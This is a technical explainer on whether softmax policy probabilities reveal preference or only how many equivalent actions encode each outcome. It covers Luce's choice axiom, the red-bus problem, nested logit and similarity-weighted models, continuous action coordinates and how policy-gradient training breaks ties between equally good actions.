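# Do a learned policy's output probabilities show preference or the way its actions are encoded?

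## Actions, outcomes and what it means for a policy to prefer something

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. For example, a program that plays a video game takes in the picture on the screen and gives a probability for every button. A language model also has a policy, and its actions are tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up its text. Because it picks one token after another, the probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Researchers can often read these probabilities directly, so they may treat them as a measure of what a system prefers. If a model gives 75% to one reply and 25% to another, they might infer that it prefers the first.

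Different actions often produce the same outcome. For example, two buttons may cause the same move, or two sentences may give the same answer. An outcome can therefore have a high probability either because the policy favours it or because many actions produce it, and the probability alone isn't enough to determine which.

### From scores to probabilities

Most learned policies do not arrive at probabilities in one go. The network first computes a score for each action, which practitioners call a logit, and a formula named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It exponentiates every score and divides by the sum. With h(a) for the score of action a, and b running over all available actions:

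π(a) = exp(h(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(h(b)/τ)

The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in score affect the probabilities. Two actions with scores 1 and 0 have probabilities of 73% and 27% at τ = 1, and 88% and 12% at τ = 0.5. Adding 1,000 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The fuller notation π(a | s) includes the situation, or state, s.

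The scores come from training. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error. It acts and receives a reward, a number that the designers attach to certain events, and training makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, with rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. If a piece of cheese gives a reward of 10 and the mouse reaches it on its third move, then at γ = 0.9 its first move has a value of 10 × 0.9², or 8.1.

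The scores can be action values. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) describes softmax over Q as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning (with β for 1/τ). Other methods train scores that can't be interpreted as amounts of reward, which researchers still call "action preferences". The name is unfortunate because each score belongs to an action and may not show anything about how the policy ranks outcomes.

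### One outcome, several encodings

Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes containing cheese. The mouse can go up, down, left or right or do nothing, and reaching the cheese earns a reward of +10 (see their companion paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023). But the network has fifteen outputs, because Langosco and colleagues, who trained it, used a single architecture for all their games, and fifteen actions is the standard interface of Procgen, the collection of games that includes the maze. Three of the outputs move the mouse left, three move it right, one moves it up, one moves it down and seven do nothing.

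Now suppose that all fifteen scores are equal. Each output gets a probability of 1/15, so the mouse stands still 47% of the time, goes left 20% of the time and goes up less than 7% of the time. The policy has no preference for standing still or against vertical movement. The percentages differ only because some outcomes have more outputs than others.

Some vocabulary helps here. An encoding is one particular action, action sequence or string that produces an outcome or expresses a meaning. Actions that lead to the same outcome are equivalent, as are strings that say the same thing, and the number of encodings that an outcome has is its multiplicity, n. The class probability of an outcome A is the sum over all its encodings:

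π(A) = Σ π(a), for every encoding a of A

Turner and colleagues use class probabilities to draw the arrows that display the mouse's tendencies, adding up the probabilities of the outputs that cause each move. In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) define an action's redundancy score as the total probability of all *other* actions that lead to the same next state. Adding the action's own probability to this score gives the class probability.

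For text, Pitis offers a made-up case. A language model chooses among eleven candidate replies with equal action values, ten of which are paraphrases of one another while the eleventh says something different. Under softmax each reply gets one eleventh, so the paraphrases together get about 91% and the odd one out about 9%. Someone who compares single strings finds a tie, and someone who compares meanings finds a lead of ten to one. (Work on language models calls this splitting of probability among wordings of one answer surface form competition.)

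This all depends on when two actions count as the same. Where each action has one definite result, Baram and colleagues treat two actions as equivalent in a given state if both lead to the same next state. Two actions can therefore be equivalent in some states and different in others. For example, "up" and "do nothing" have different results in the middle of a corridor, but both leave the mouse where it is when there is a wall directly above it. If chance also affects the result, two actions may give nearly the same probabilities for each next state, so redundancy becomes a matter of degree.

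Equal reward is another possible criterion. Two squares that each hold cheese worth 10 are one outcome by reward but two by position, while two buttons that lead to the same square count as different if pressing one uses energy and so lowers the reward. For text, the usual criterion is sameness of meaning. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are then the same answer to a question about Australia's capital, though a reader who insisted on one-word answers would separate them. Whether an action is redundant therefore depends on the criterion someone chooses. That criterion also hides any preference between the things it groups together. For example, class probabilities that pool short and long replies would not show a model's strong preference for short ones.

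The word "parameterisation" has two uses that are easy to confuse. Most often it refers to the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network that computes the policy. The maze network has about 3.5 million of them, and a network with entirely different weights could produce the same fifteen probabilities. The word can also refer to the list of actions the policy chooses from, which is partly a matter of convention. The companion paper gives the maze game five actions. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) gives it fifteen, but builds its training data from only four, the moves up, down, left and right. Whether output probabilities show preference or encoding is a question about the action list, and it applies equally to all networks that use the same list, whatever their weights.

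### Order, strength and ties

In the smallest useful case, outcome A has three encodings, a1, a2 and a3, and outcome B has one, b. A policy that picks uniformly among these four actions gives each a probability of 1/4, so A has a class probability of 3/4 and B has 1/4, even though these probabilities reflect no preference.

Claims about what a policy prefers can be of at least three kinds, and one can be true while another is false. They can be about order (A ranks above B), strength (A ranks above B by a certain amount), or ties (whether A and B rank equally).

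Probabilities alone don't show how strongly a policy prefers an outcome, even when every outcome has exactly one encoding. Action values of 2 and 1 at temperature 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do action values of 20 and 10 at temperature 10. As Pitis points out, choices determine only the product of the inverse temperature and the scale of the rewards, not either one separately. Saying that a policy prefers A "twice as much" therefore means nothing until someone fixes one of them. Probabilities do show the order of individual action values, because the action with the higher value has the higher probability at any positive temperature.

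The number of encodings causes the most confusion when outcomes are tied, because "no preference" can mean two things. It can mean that every action is equally likely, which gives A a probability of 3/4, or that every outcome is equally likely, which gives A 1/2. Baram and colleagues use a similar case, in which two actions lead to one state and a third leads to another, to show that a policy can be as random as possible over actions without being as random as possible over next states. To split probability evenly between the states, the two equivalent actions must have a total probability of 1/2, but they can divide it in any way, even with one action getting all of it. A difference in probability between two encodings of the same outcome, however large, is therefore not evidence of a preference between outcomes.

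### A test that a measure of preference has to pass

Because all three claims concern outcomes, any measure of preference between outcomes must be encoding-invariant, meaning that it stays the same when someone splits one encoding into several equivalent ones or merges several into one. Wiring a fourth button to outcome A changes neither A nor B, so a number that changes when the button is added depends on the wiring.

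The test has to apply to the whole procedure that generates the probabilities, and not just to a finished set of them. Given a finished set, anyone can cut a1's quarter into two eighths and observe that A still adds up to 3/4, but that is bookkeeping. The informative version is to change the list of actions and then let the same choice rule, or the same training, produce the probabilities afresh. For the policy that picks uniformly, the results are these:

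| Encodings of A | Each encoding of A | A in total | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1/5 |

The class probability of A fails the test, rising from 1/2 to 4/5 while A and B stay exactly what they were. The probability of a single encoding fails too. What does hold steady is the ratio between one encoding of A and the one encoding of B, which is 1 in every row, and here that ratio gives the correct reading, a tie. (Decision theorists call the general condition, that adding options leaves the ratio of two others alone, independence of irrelevant alternatives.)

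The ratio between single encodings is not always the right quantity to examine. Suppose a policy imitates a record of what people did, and those people brought about A three quarters of the time, spreading their presses evenly over its three buttons. If they are given a fourth button for A and care only about the result, they will spread the same presses over four. The imitating policy then still gives A a total probability of 3/4, but the ratio between one encoding of A and b drops from 1 to 3/4. Adding a button therefore changes the ratio but not the class probability, the reverse of the uniform case. Yet this policy and the uniform one had identical output probabilities before the button was added. They differ in whether a new encoding of an action adds to that action's total probability or takes a share from its existing encodings, and telling which requires knowing how the probabilities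 came about.

Action values pass the test in this small example, because a1, a2 and a3 all have the value of A, and a fourth copy would too. They may fail it in longer tasks, because Q depends on what the policy does later, and extra buttons at later steps could change that.

Caring about the number of routes to an outcome can be reasonable, but it is a preference about menus of options. Three buttons are safer than one if buttons sometimes break, and Pitis takes as a premise that being able to choose has value beyond the value of what one ends up choosing, so a larger menu may be worth more than a smaller one. Anyone who wants to attribute this preference to a policy should treat "A with three working buttons" as a separate outcome, and then apply the test to outcomes described in this way.

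Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. The imitating policy passes with a class probability of 3/4, but this may be only a habit. The same doubt applies to the maze network, which is a real system. During its training the cheese was always within the top-right five-by-five squares, and in new mazes the mouse often heads for that corner even when the cheese is somewhere else. Turner and colleagues looked at mazes with a fork, where the mouse has to choose between the way to the cheese and the way to the corner. It got the cheese in 69.1% of 2,000 held-out mazes, and was more likely to do so when the cheese was closer to the corner. Straight-line distance to the cheese also made a difference after they controlled for path length, although the network sees the whole maze at once. They conclude that the network has some kind of top-right goal along with others, but the pull of the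 corner could also be called a habit left over from training. Adding up the fifteen outputs correctly does not settle whether the pull is a goal or a habit. A network retrained with five outputs would presumably have picked up the same pull, since its rewards would have come from the same corner.

With language models, the frequency of words in ordinary text can have the same effect as habit in the maze. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined how models choose among acceptable answers to questions with no right one, such as what to name a child. They identified 29 aspects of short answers, including length, alphabetical order, popularity and spoken sound, and found that models tend to have strong and reproducible preferences for or against some of them. A leaning towards short names or names early in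 the alphabet depends on spelling, so it might well change if the same name were written differently. A leaning towards popular names is harder to dismiss as an effect of spelling. Even if we add up the probability of every sentence that proposes a given name, a popular name could still have a higher total than a rare one simply because people write it more often.

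## Softmax choice counts every encoding as a separate option

A policy that chooses by softmax over action values is the easiest kind to analyse, because value and multiplicity affect its probabilities as two separate terms. Suppose that all n_A encodings of outcome A have the action value Q_A, and all n_B encodings of B have the value Q_B. Softmax gives each encoding of A a probability proportional to exp(Q_A/τ), so the class probability of A is proportional to n_A × exp(Q_A/τ), and likewise for B. Dividing one by the other removes the denominator they share, and taking the logarithm gives the log odds of B against A:

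log[π(B)/π(A)] = (Q_B − Q_A)/τ + log(n_B/n_A)

The log odds are zero when both outcomes are equally likely and positive when B is more likely. The term (Q_B − Q_A)/τ depends on which outcome is better and by how much, while log(n_B/n_A) depends only on how many encodings each outcome has.

In the earlier example, three buttons lead to A and one leads to B. If B is better by 1, the log odds of B at τ = 1 are 1 − log 3, or about −0.10, so the policy picks B only 47.5% of the time. At τ = 0.5 the value term doubles, the log odds rise to 0.90, and the policy picks B 71% of the time. The two outcomes are equally likely at a temperature of about 0.91. At much higher temperatures, the probability of B falls towards 1/4, its share of the buttons.

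Giving an action n encodings therefore has the same effect as giving it one encoding and adding τ log n to its value. With three buttons, this bonus is 1.10 units of reward at τ = 1 and 0.55 at τ = 0.5. If the maze network's scores were action values, moving up, which has one output, would need a value 1.95τ higher than standing still, which has seven, to be equally likely.

Lowering the temperature shrinks this bonus but doesn't change its effect on ties. If A and B are equally good, the value term is zero, so the policy picks A three quarters of the time at every temperature.

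### Using temperature to separate value from multiplicity

Only one of the two terms contains τ, so changing the temperature can separate them. The log odds form a straight line when plotted against 1/τ. Its slope is the difference in value, Q_B − Q_A, and its intercept at 1/τ = 0 is log(n_B/n_A). In the example, the log odds are −0.10 at 1/τ = 1 and 0.90 at 1/τ = 2, so the slope is 1 and the intercept is −1.10, or log(1/3). The class probabilities at two temperatures are therefore enough to work out that B is better by 1 and that A has three times as many encodings.

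This works only if all the encodings of an outcome have the same value. Suppose the three buttons for A have values of 0, −1 and −2, perhaps because two of them use energy, and the button for B has a value of 1. The plot is then a curve, because all three buttons count almost equally at high temperatures but only the best one matters at low temperatures. A line through the points at τ = 1 and τ = 0.5 has a slope of 1.26, although the best button for A is worse than B by only 1. Its intercept implies about two encodings of A, although there are three. Measuring at more than two temperatures would reveal the curvature.

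The test also assumes that the scores contain only value, and that the values stay fixed as the temperature changes. In a long task the values may change, because the temperature also affects later choices. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, discuss a chooser whose score for option a is u(a)/τ + α(a), where u(a) is the option's utility and α(a) is a bias towards it. (They write λ for τ.) The bias doesn't change with the temperature, so it becomes part of the intercept. A single button for A with a bias of 1.10 would produce the same line as three buttons with no bias.

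With a finished network, the error can go the other way. Suppose a policy imitates people who bring about A and B equally often and spread their presses for A evenly over its three buttons. Each of these buttons has a probability of 1/6, and b has a probability of 1/2. If the scores are the logarithms of these probabilities, the score for b is higher by log 3. Sampling from the policy at temperature τ then gives log odds of B over A of (log 3)/τ − log 3. The intercept is right, but the slope suggests that B is better by log 3, or about 1.10, when the people were indifferent. The number of buttons had already affected the scores before they were divided by the temperature. A language model trained to predict text also has scores of this kind, so changing its sampling temperature doesn't by itself isolate what it values.

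### Luce's axiom and the two buses

The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce brought the softmax rule into the study of choice with the choice axiom he published in 1959. In Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' version of the axiom, the probability of choosing an option from a large set equals the probability of choosing any option from a smaller subset that contains it, times the probability of choosing that option when only the subset is available. For example, the chance that a customer orders tea from the full menu is the chance that she orders any hot drink, times the chance that she picks tea when only hot drinks are offered.

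The axiom is equivalent to independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. If tea is twice as likely as coffee on one menu, it is twice as likely on every menu that includes both. Luce proved that a chooser who gives every option some chance satisfies the axiom exactly when each option a has a number α(a) such that a softmax over the numbers on a menu gives the choice probabilities. α(a) can be the log odds of a against any fixed reference option. The theorem doesn't establish what α measures, which could be value, habit or anything else that stays with the option from one menu to another.

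Gerard Debreu objected in 1960 that Luce's rule goes wrong when some options are nearly the same. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976), a survey of models of choice between separate alternatives, illustrates this with a pony and a bicycle. Suppose people split evenly between the two, and then a second bicycle is added that differs only in colour. We would expect half to still want the pony and the other half to divide between the bicycles, giving 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. But Luce's rule gives each option 1/3, so the bicycles' combined share rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

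The better-known version of the objection has a traveller choosing between a car and a blue bus. Blavatskyy (2023) explains that if the bus company adds an otherwise identical red bus, the traveller should be as likely as before to drive and half as likely to take the blue bus. Faro (2023), in *The Luce model with replicas*, credits the example to Debreu and its fame to McFadden. Bierlaire's lecture *Nested logit* gives the car and bus the same travel time and lets nothing else affect their utility. Under Luce's rule, the probability of driving still falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when the red bus is added. The fall comes from the log(n_B/n_A) term, because the red bus and the blue bus are two encodings of going by bus.

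Replacing the exponential with another function wouldn't help. McFadden considers every rule in which the probabilities depend only on a score for each option. If such a rule gives the pony 1/2 and each bicycle 1/4, the pony must have a higher score than either bicycle. The rule must then also favour the pony when only one bicycle is offered, but people split evenly between those two. He concludes that any workable rule must account for how similar the options are. The four buttons are a simpler example of the same problem. If all four scores are equal, a rule that uses only scores must treat b the same as a1.

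Softmax is equivalent to adding an independent random error to each score and choosing the highest total, if the errors follow a particular lopsided bell-shaped distribution, now usually called the Gumbel distribution. A's extra probability comes from having three buttons, which give it three draws to B's one. The best of three draws is higher on average than a single draw by τ log 3, which is the bonus calculated above. In people, much of the randomness may instead come from differences in taste. McFadden describes a model in which some people like animals and others like machines, while the errors for individual options are small. Someone who definitely prefers the pony to the first bicycle will almost certainly prefer it to the second as well, so adding a second bicycle gives bicycles hardly any advantage.

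### How independence forces the exponential form

Luce meant to describe how people choose. Pitis uses similar axioms to argue about how an artificial agent should choose, and he separates the agent's choices from chance events in the environment.

For chance, he applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of expected utility to lotteries over fixed plans. He adds dynamic consistency, which means that if two plans start with the same action, the agent ranks them by the expected value of what follows. Together these axioms lead to rewards and discounts from which action values can be computed. For choice, he requires IIA and monotonicity of both the agent's probabilities and the value of its menu. For probabilities, IIA means that the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their action values, and monotonicity means that a better action always has a higher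 probability. For menu value, IIA means that an action's probability depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it, and monotonicity means that improving an action never makes the menu worse.

The step from IIA to softmax is short. Let ψ(d) be the ratio between the probabilities of two actions whose values differ by d. Take three actions a, b and c, where a is better than b by d1 and b is better than c by d2. The ratio of a to b, times the ratio of b to c, has to equal the ratio of a to c:

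ψ(d1) × ψ(d2) = ψ(d1 + d2)

If a lead of 1 makes an action twice as likely, a lead of 2 must make it four times as likely and a lead of 3 eight times. Because ψ must also increase with d, the equation holds for all differences only if ψ(d) = exp(d/τ) for some positive τ, which the argument does not determine. The probabilities are therefore softmax probabilities.

Three actions are necessary because two actions give only one probability ratio, which has no other ratios to be consistent with. Any increasing function of the difference in value will then do, if the two probabilities add up to 1. For example, Thurstone's 1927 model, which McFadden also surveys, has normally distributed errors. With suitable units, a difference of 1 gives the better action a probability of 84% and a ratio of 5.3, and a difference of 2 gives 97.7% and a ratio of 43. For two actions, this satisfies the policy part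 of IIA. But if three actions had values of 2, 1 and 0, multiplying the two ratios of 5.3 would give a ratio of 28 between the first and third actions, rather than 43. A record of choices between two actions therefore can't establish that the chooser uses softmax.

Pitis uses the part of IIA that concerns menu value to derive an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over actions. He calls this part a strong assumption. It has the odd consequence that if four buttons are equally good and τ = 1, removing any one of them reduces the value of the menu by 0.29, even if an exact copy of the button remains.

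Pitis himself gives a set of actions that the axioms don't suit, the earlier case of ten paraphrases and one distinct reply. The distinct reply would need an action value 2.3τ higher to be as likely as the ten combined. He attributes the distortion to IIA combined with treating differently worded replies as independent alternatives. The theorem therefore gives a reason to use softmax when the options are genuinely separate, but not when some are duplicates.

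### Removing an option and checking the ratio

Pitis suggests testing whether a chooser satisfies IIA by fixing two actions and checking whether the logarithm of their probability ratio changes when other actions are added or removed. It doesn't change under softmax with fixed scores, just as the uniform policy's ratio between a1 and b stayed the same however many buttons A had.

This result is trivial for a finished network, because deleting one output and rescaling the rest leaves the ratios between the remaining outputs unchanged, whatever the network has learned. Like the test of encoding-invariance, this test is informative only when the chooser can respond to the new list, for example when engineers retrain the policy or experimenters offer people fewer routes. The earlier policy that imitated people's button presses fails this test.

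However, a changed ratio doesn't prove that duplicates are the cause. Many learning agents use ε-greedy, a rule that picks the best action except on a small fraction of moves, when it picks at random. If that fraction is 10%, the better of two actions is 19 times as likely to be picked as the other. Adding a third, worse action that duplicates neither of them raises the ratio to 28.

Pitis gives another example with Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a guess at each action's value from its current beliefs and takes the action with the highest guess. The guess for action a is 2 or 5, and the guess for action b is 0 or 4, each with equal chance. Action a wins in three of the four equally likely cases, so the ratio of a's probability to b's is 3 to 1. If the agent also has an action c whose value is known to be 3, c wins when the guesses for a and b are 2 and 0. Action a used to win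 that case, so the ratio drops to 2 to 1. Action c takes probability only from a, even though it is not a copy of a.

### Grouping similar options into nests

Economists' usual answer to the two buses is the nested logit model, which Pitis traces to McFadden's work of 1978 and recommends for actions that resemble one another. ("Logit" is their name for choice by softmax.) A modeller sorts the options into groups, or nests, and the chooser in effect picks a nest and then an option within it. Each nest k has a number λ between 0 and 1, and its weight in the choice between nests is

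W_k = [ Σ exp(Q(a)/(λτ)) ]^λ, summing over the options a in nest k

The lecture slides *Generalized Extreme Value Models* explain that λ measures how independent the options in a nest are, and that modellers estimate it from data. In the noisy-score picture, options in the same nest have errors that tend to rise and fall together. The software guide *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* gives 1 − λ as a measure of this correlation. If every λ is 1, the errors are independent and the model is ordinary softmax.

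When a nest contains n options of equal value Q, the sum is n × exp(Q/(λτ)), and raising it to the power λ gives n^λ × exp(Q/τ). Multiplicity therefore counts as n^λ instead of n, and if all nests have the same λ, the log odds become

log[π(B)/π(A)] = (Q_B − Q_A)/τ + λ log(n_B/n_A)

For ten equally good paraphrases in one nest and a single distinct reply in another, the results are:

| λ | Weight of the ten paraphrases, relative to the distinct reply | Their total probability |
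|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 56% |
| close to 0 | close to 1 | close to 50% |

At λ = 0.1, doubling the number of paraphrases to twenty raises their total probability only from 56% to 57%. The model is therefore nearly encoding-invariant for small λ, but it is exactly invariant only in the limit as λ goes to zero. In that limit, each nest has the weight of its best option, so adding an equally good or worse duplicate has no effect.

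A small λ also lowers the effective temperature within the nest, because the formula divides by λτ there. At τ = 1, a paraphrase that is better than another by 0.1 is about 1.1 times as likely under softmax, but about 2.7 times as likely in a nest with λ = 0.1. The model can therefore restore the balance between meanings while making the choice of wording more uneven.

Someone also has to decide which options belong in the same nest. For travel choices, data can help, since a modeller can observe whether a new bus line takes its passengers mainly from other buses or from cars. A designer who wants a policy to ignore multiplicity must decide which actions count as the same, and the model provides no criterion for this. Economists have proposed other repairs. Blavatskyy weakens the IIA axiom, while Faro builds the idea of a replica into Luce's model and argues that the result is simpler than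 other solutions to the duplicates problem. Both repairs are meant to stop the red bus from taking passengers from the car.

### Weighting options by how similar they are

Nests have sharp boundaries, so they suit distinct options like buses better than movements that vary continuously. A robot arm, for example, can reach a cup by infinitely many paths, each slightly different from the next. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) developed an alternative for such cases in *LESS is More*. Robotics programs often infer what a person wants from how the person moves. The standard assumption is that people choose paths by softmax over reward, which is called Boltzmann rationality.

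They start from the attribute rule of Gul and colleagues, in which a person first chooses an attribute and then an option that has it. If the attribute is the outcome, a person facing the four equally good buttons would pick A or B with probability 1/2 each, and then one of the three buttons for A with probability 1/3. Exact duplicates thus divide one share between them. LESS, short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections", extends this to options that are merely similar:

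p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(φ(ξ))) / ∫ s(φ(ξ), ξ′) dξ′

Here ξ is a path, φ(ξ) is a list of its features (such as its length or its distance from an obstacle), R is the reward, and s measures how similar ξ is to another path ξ′. The integral is larger for paths that have many near-duplicates, so dividing by it reduces their weight. Three identical paths, with no other paths similar to them, each get a third of their usual weight.

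Bobu and colleagues let similarity fall off smoothly with the distance between features, at a rate set by a bandwidth σ. If σ is very large, all paths count as alike, so they all have the same divisor and the model becomes ordinary softmax again. If σ is very small, only exact duplicates share their weight. Correcting for near-duplicates therefore needs a bandwidth between these extremes. The method chooses σ automatically by fitting a density to a sample of paths.

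An experiment tested the model on 80 people recruited online, three of whom were excluded for failing an attention check. Participants chose a route across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. The control group saw one good route on each side of the obstacle, mirror images of each other, and 47.5% of them went left. The other group saw two extra routes on the right with the same length and number of turns. If everyone chose by softmax, the share going left should have dropped to 23%, while LESS predicted that it would stay at 47.5%. Of the 37 people in that group, 15 (41%) went left.

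The result is closer to LESS, and a statistical test rejected the softmax prediction (p < 0.05) but not the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). With so few people, failing to reject LESS is only weak support for it. The tests also treat 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 participants. A rough calculation that allows for this uncertainty gives p ≈ 0.08 for the softmax prediction, so the evidence against softmax is weaker than the first test suggests. The drop from 47.5% to 41% could be chance, or extra routes could have a real effect that is much smaller than softmax implies. In a nested logit model, the drop corresponds to a λ of roughly a quarter. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right-hand routes over the other two.

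The choice of model also affects what a robot learns from watching someone. A robot that assumes softmax treats a path from a crowded region as weak evidence about the person's goals, because many other good paths were available, and a path from a sparse region as strong evidence. Bobu and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model and found that a robot inferred the true goals better when it assumed the model that had generated the demonstrations. They then asked twelve people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. The robot could consider only a sample of possible paths, and the researchers tested whether its conclusions varied from one sample to another. When the robot learned from one person at a time, its conclusions were generally steadier with LESS in two of the three tasks, although in the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop the advantage vanished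 with large samples. When it learned from all twelve people together, its conclusions were steadier with softmax.

LESS also depends on features that someone has to choose. If people see two routes as different because of a feature missing from the list, such as the view, the model will wrongly treat the routes as near-duplicates. Bobu and colleagues found that LESS still did better in a simulation where the robot lacked two relevant features, but they had used LESS to generate the demonstrations, and they say they can't tell whether the method is robust to such gaps.

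### When the options really are distinct

IIA is still a reasonable assumption when each option leads to a different outcome. If someone is choosing between tea and coffee, adding soup to the menu shouldn't change which of the two she prefers or by how much. Pitis points out that IIA also lets designers add or remove an agent's actions without recalibrating its relative preferences among the rest. The travel-modelling guide *Nested Logit Model* similarly explains that the plain softmax model is widely used because it is simple, easy to estimate and able to accommodate new alternatives.

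Looking back in 1977, Luce thought the axiom's greatest strength might be as a "canon of probabilistic rationality". Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues support this with a theorem that also covers choosers who never pick some options. Such a chooser satisfies Luce's axiom exactly when she first narrows every menu to the best options under one consistent ranking, then breaks ties among them with softmax probabilities. This is a strong form of consistency, but it doesn't stop duplicates from affecting the probabilities, since picking uniformly among the four buttons also satisfies the axiom.

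IIA also lets us recover differences in value from a softmax policy. In the example where B is better by 1 and τ = 1, the policy gives b a probability of 47.5% and each button for A 17.5%. The ratio between b and any one of A's buttons is 2.72, and its logarithm is 1, the correct difference in value. Rewiring more buttons to A would not change this ratio. We can therefore recover the difference from the probabilities of individual buttons, as long as the scores contain only value and the temperature is known. Adding up the probabilities of A's buttons obscures it.

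### Actions on a continuous scale

Many policies choose from a continuous range, such as a steering angle or the force on a joint, so there are no separate options to count. Any exact value has zero probability, so the policy uses a probability density, which gives probabilities to ranges of values. Making the density proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ) also requires a base measure, a rule for how much each part of the range counts before value has any influence. Pitis describes the base measure as an additional modelling input and notes that Soft Actor-Critic, a popular algorithm for continuous control, uses ordinary length, area or volume in whatever coordinates its designers have chosen for the actions.

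Suppose a policy sets a throttle a between 0 and 1, and all settings are equally good. If the base measure is uniform over a, the policy picks a setting below 1/4 with probability 1/4. An engineer might instead describe the same throttle by u = √a, which also runs from 0 to 1. Settings of a below 1/4 correspond to values of u below 1/2, so a policy that is uniform over u picks one of them with probability 1/2, even though the throttle is the same and its settings are still equally good.

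The policy's probabilities still depend on the coordinate when A and B have unequal values. Suppose settings of a below 1/4 lead to B and the rest lead to A, with B better by 1 and τ = 1. In terms of a, the range for A is three times as long as the range for B, and the policy picks B 47.5% of the time, as it did with three buttons against one. In terms of u, the ranges are equally long, and the policy picks B 73% of the time. The log(n_B/n_A) term has become the logarithm of a ratio of lengths, which depends on the coordinate. The ratio changes only when a new coordinate stretches some parts of the range more than others, so a change of units, such as from degrees to radians, is harmless.

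LESS reduces the dependence on how someone describes the paths, because it measures crowding by features. But its predictions still depend on how the features are encoded. For example, replacing the distance to an obstacle with its square would change which paths count as close together, and therefore change the predicted choices.

Differential entropy, the usual measure of how random a continuous policy is, shifts in the same way because it is the average negative logarithm of the density, which changes with the coordinate. Calculated in terms of a, the policy uniform over a has entropy 0 and the policy uniform over u has entropy −0.31, so the first is more random. Calculated in terms of u, their entropies are −0.19 and 0, which reverses the order.

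## Training on reward alone leaves ties to the starting point

Policy-gradient methods train a policy by repeatedly adjusting its scores to raise its expected reward. The resulting scores depend on where training started and how long it ran, as well as on the rewards.

Take a policy that makes a single choice and has one adjustable score θ_a for each action. At τ = 1, its expected reward is J = Σ π(b) r(b), where r(b) is the reward for action b and the sum runs over all actions. A small increase in θ_a raises π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers the probability of each other action b at the rate π(a)π(b). Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

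∂J/∂θ_a = π(a)(r(a) − J)

In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) analyse training that follows this gradient exactly, adding η times the gradient to the scores at each step. An action's score rises if the action earns more than the policy's current average, and falls if it earns less. Because of the factor π(a), scores tend to change faster for actions that the policy already takes often. The formula has no term for outcomes, so two buttons that do the same thing count as two actions with the same reward.

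### Ties under the exact gradient

Suppose the three buttons for A and the one for B all earn a reward of 1, and a fifth button, c, earns nothing. If all five scores start equal, the scores of the four good buttons change by the same amount at every step, so they stay equal while the probability of c goes to zero. Training ends with A at 3/4 and B at 1/4. Since both outcomes earned the same reward, A is more likely only because it has more buttons.

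This balance is unstable. If a1 and a2 both earn r, the gap between their scores changes at the rate

(r − J)(π(a1) − π(a2))

The gap therefore grows whenever a1 is ahead and the policy's average reward is still below r. If a1 starts at 22%, a2 at 18% and the other three buttons at 20%, a1 starts out 1.22 times as likely as a2 and is about 1.46 times as likely by the time c has fallen to 1%. In theory the gap never stops growing. The probability of c shrinks only about as fast as 1/t, where t is the number of steps, so the updates that widen the gap add up to a total that grows like log t. By a rough calculation, a1 would reach 90% only after many millions of steps. A finished policy will usually be somewhere in between, and its probabilities for A's buttons will depend on which of them was ahead early on.

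An early lead can also determine which outcome becomes more likely. Suppose someone tries to remove the effect of the action list by starting A and B at 40% each and c at 20%. A's share is split evenly among its three buttons, so b is three times as likely as any one of them and its score rises three times as fast. When c has fallen to 1%, B has 74% and A has 25%. If A had only one button, the two outcomes would have stayed equal. Having three buttons gave A a larger starting share in the first example, but here it puts A at a disadvantage because each button starts with a lower probability than b and its score rises more slowly.

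Proofs that this kind of training works don't establish how it divides probability among equally good actions. Mei and colleagues track the sum of these actions' probabilities, which goes to 1. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, show that the expected gradient is zero once all the probability is on actions with the same reward, however the policy divides it among them. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021) describes ties as an obstacle to proving how fast softmax training converges, because training may commit to one optimal action at the expense of another.

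### When one outcome is better

If b earns more than every other button, exact gradient ascent takes its probability towards 1, whether the difference is 0.01 or 10. The limit therefore shows which outcome ranks first, but not by how much. A softmax over action values would also reflect the size of the difference.

Extra buttons for A can't change which action wins here, but they may make it win more slowly. Mei and colleagues prove that, with a uniform start, rewards between 0 and 1, and η = 0.4, the probability of the best action rises at every step. They also prove that after t steps the policy's expected reward is at most 5K²/t below the best possible, where K is the number of actions. Going from two buttons to four makes this bound four times looser.

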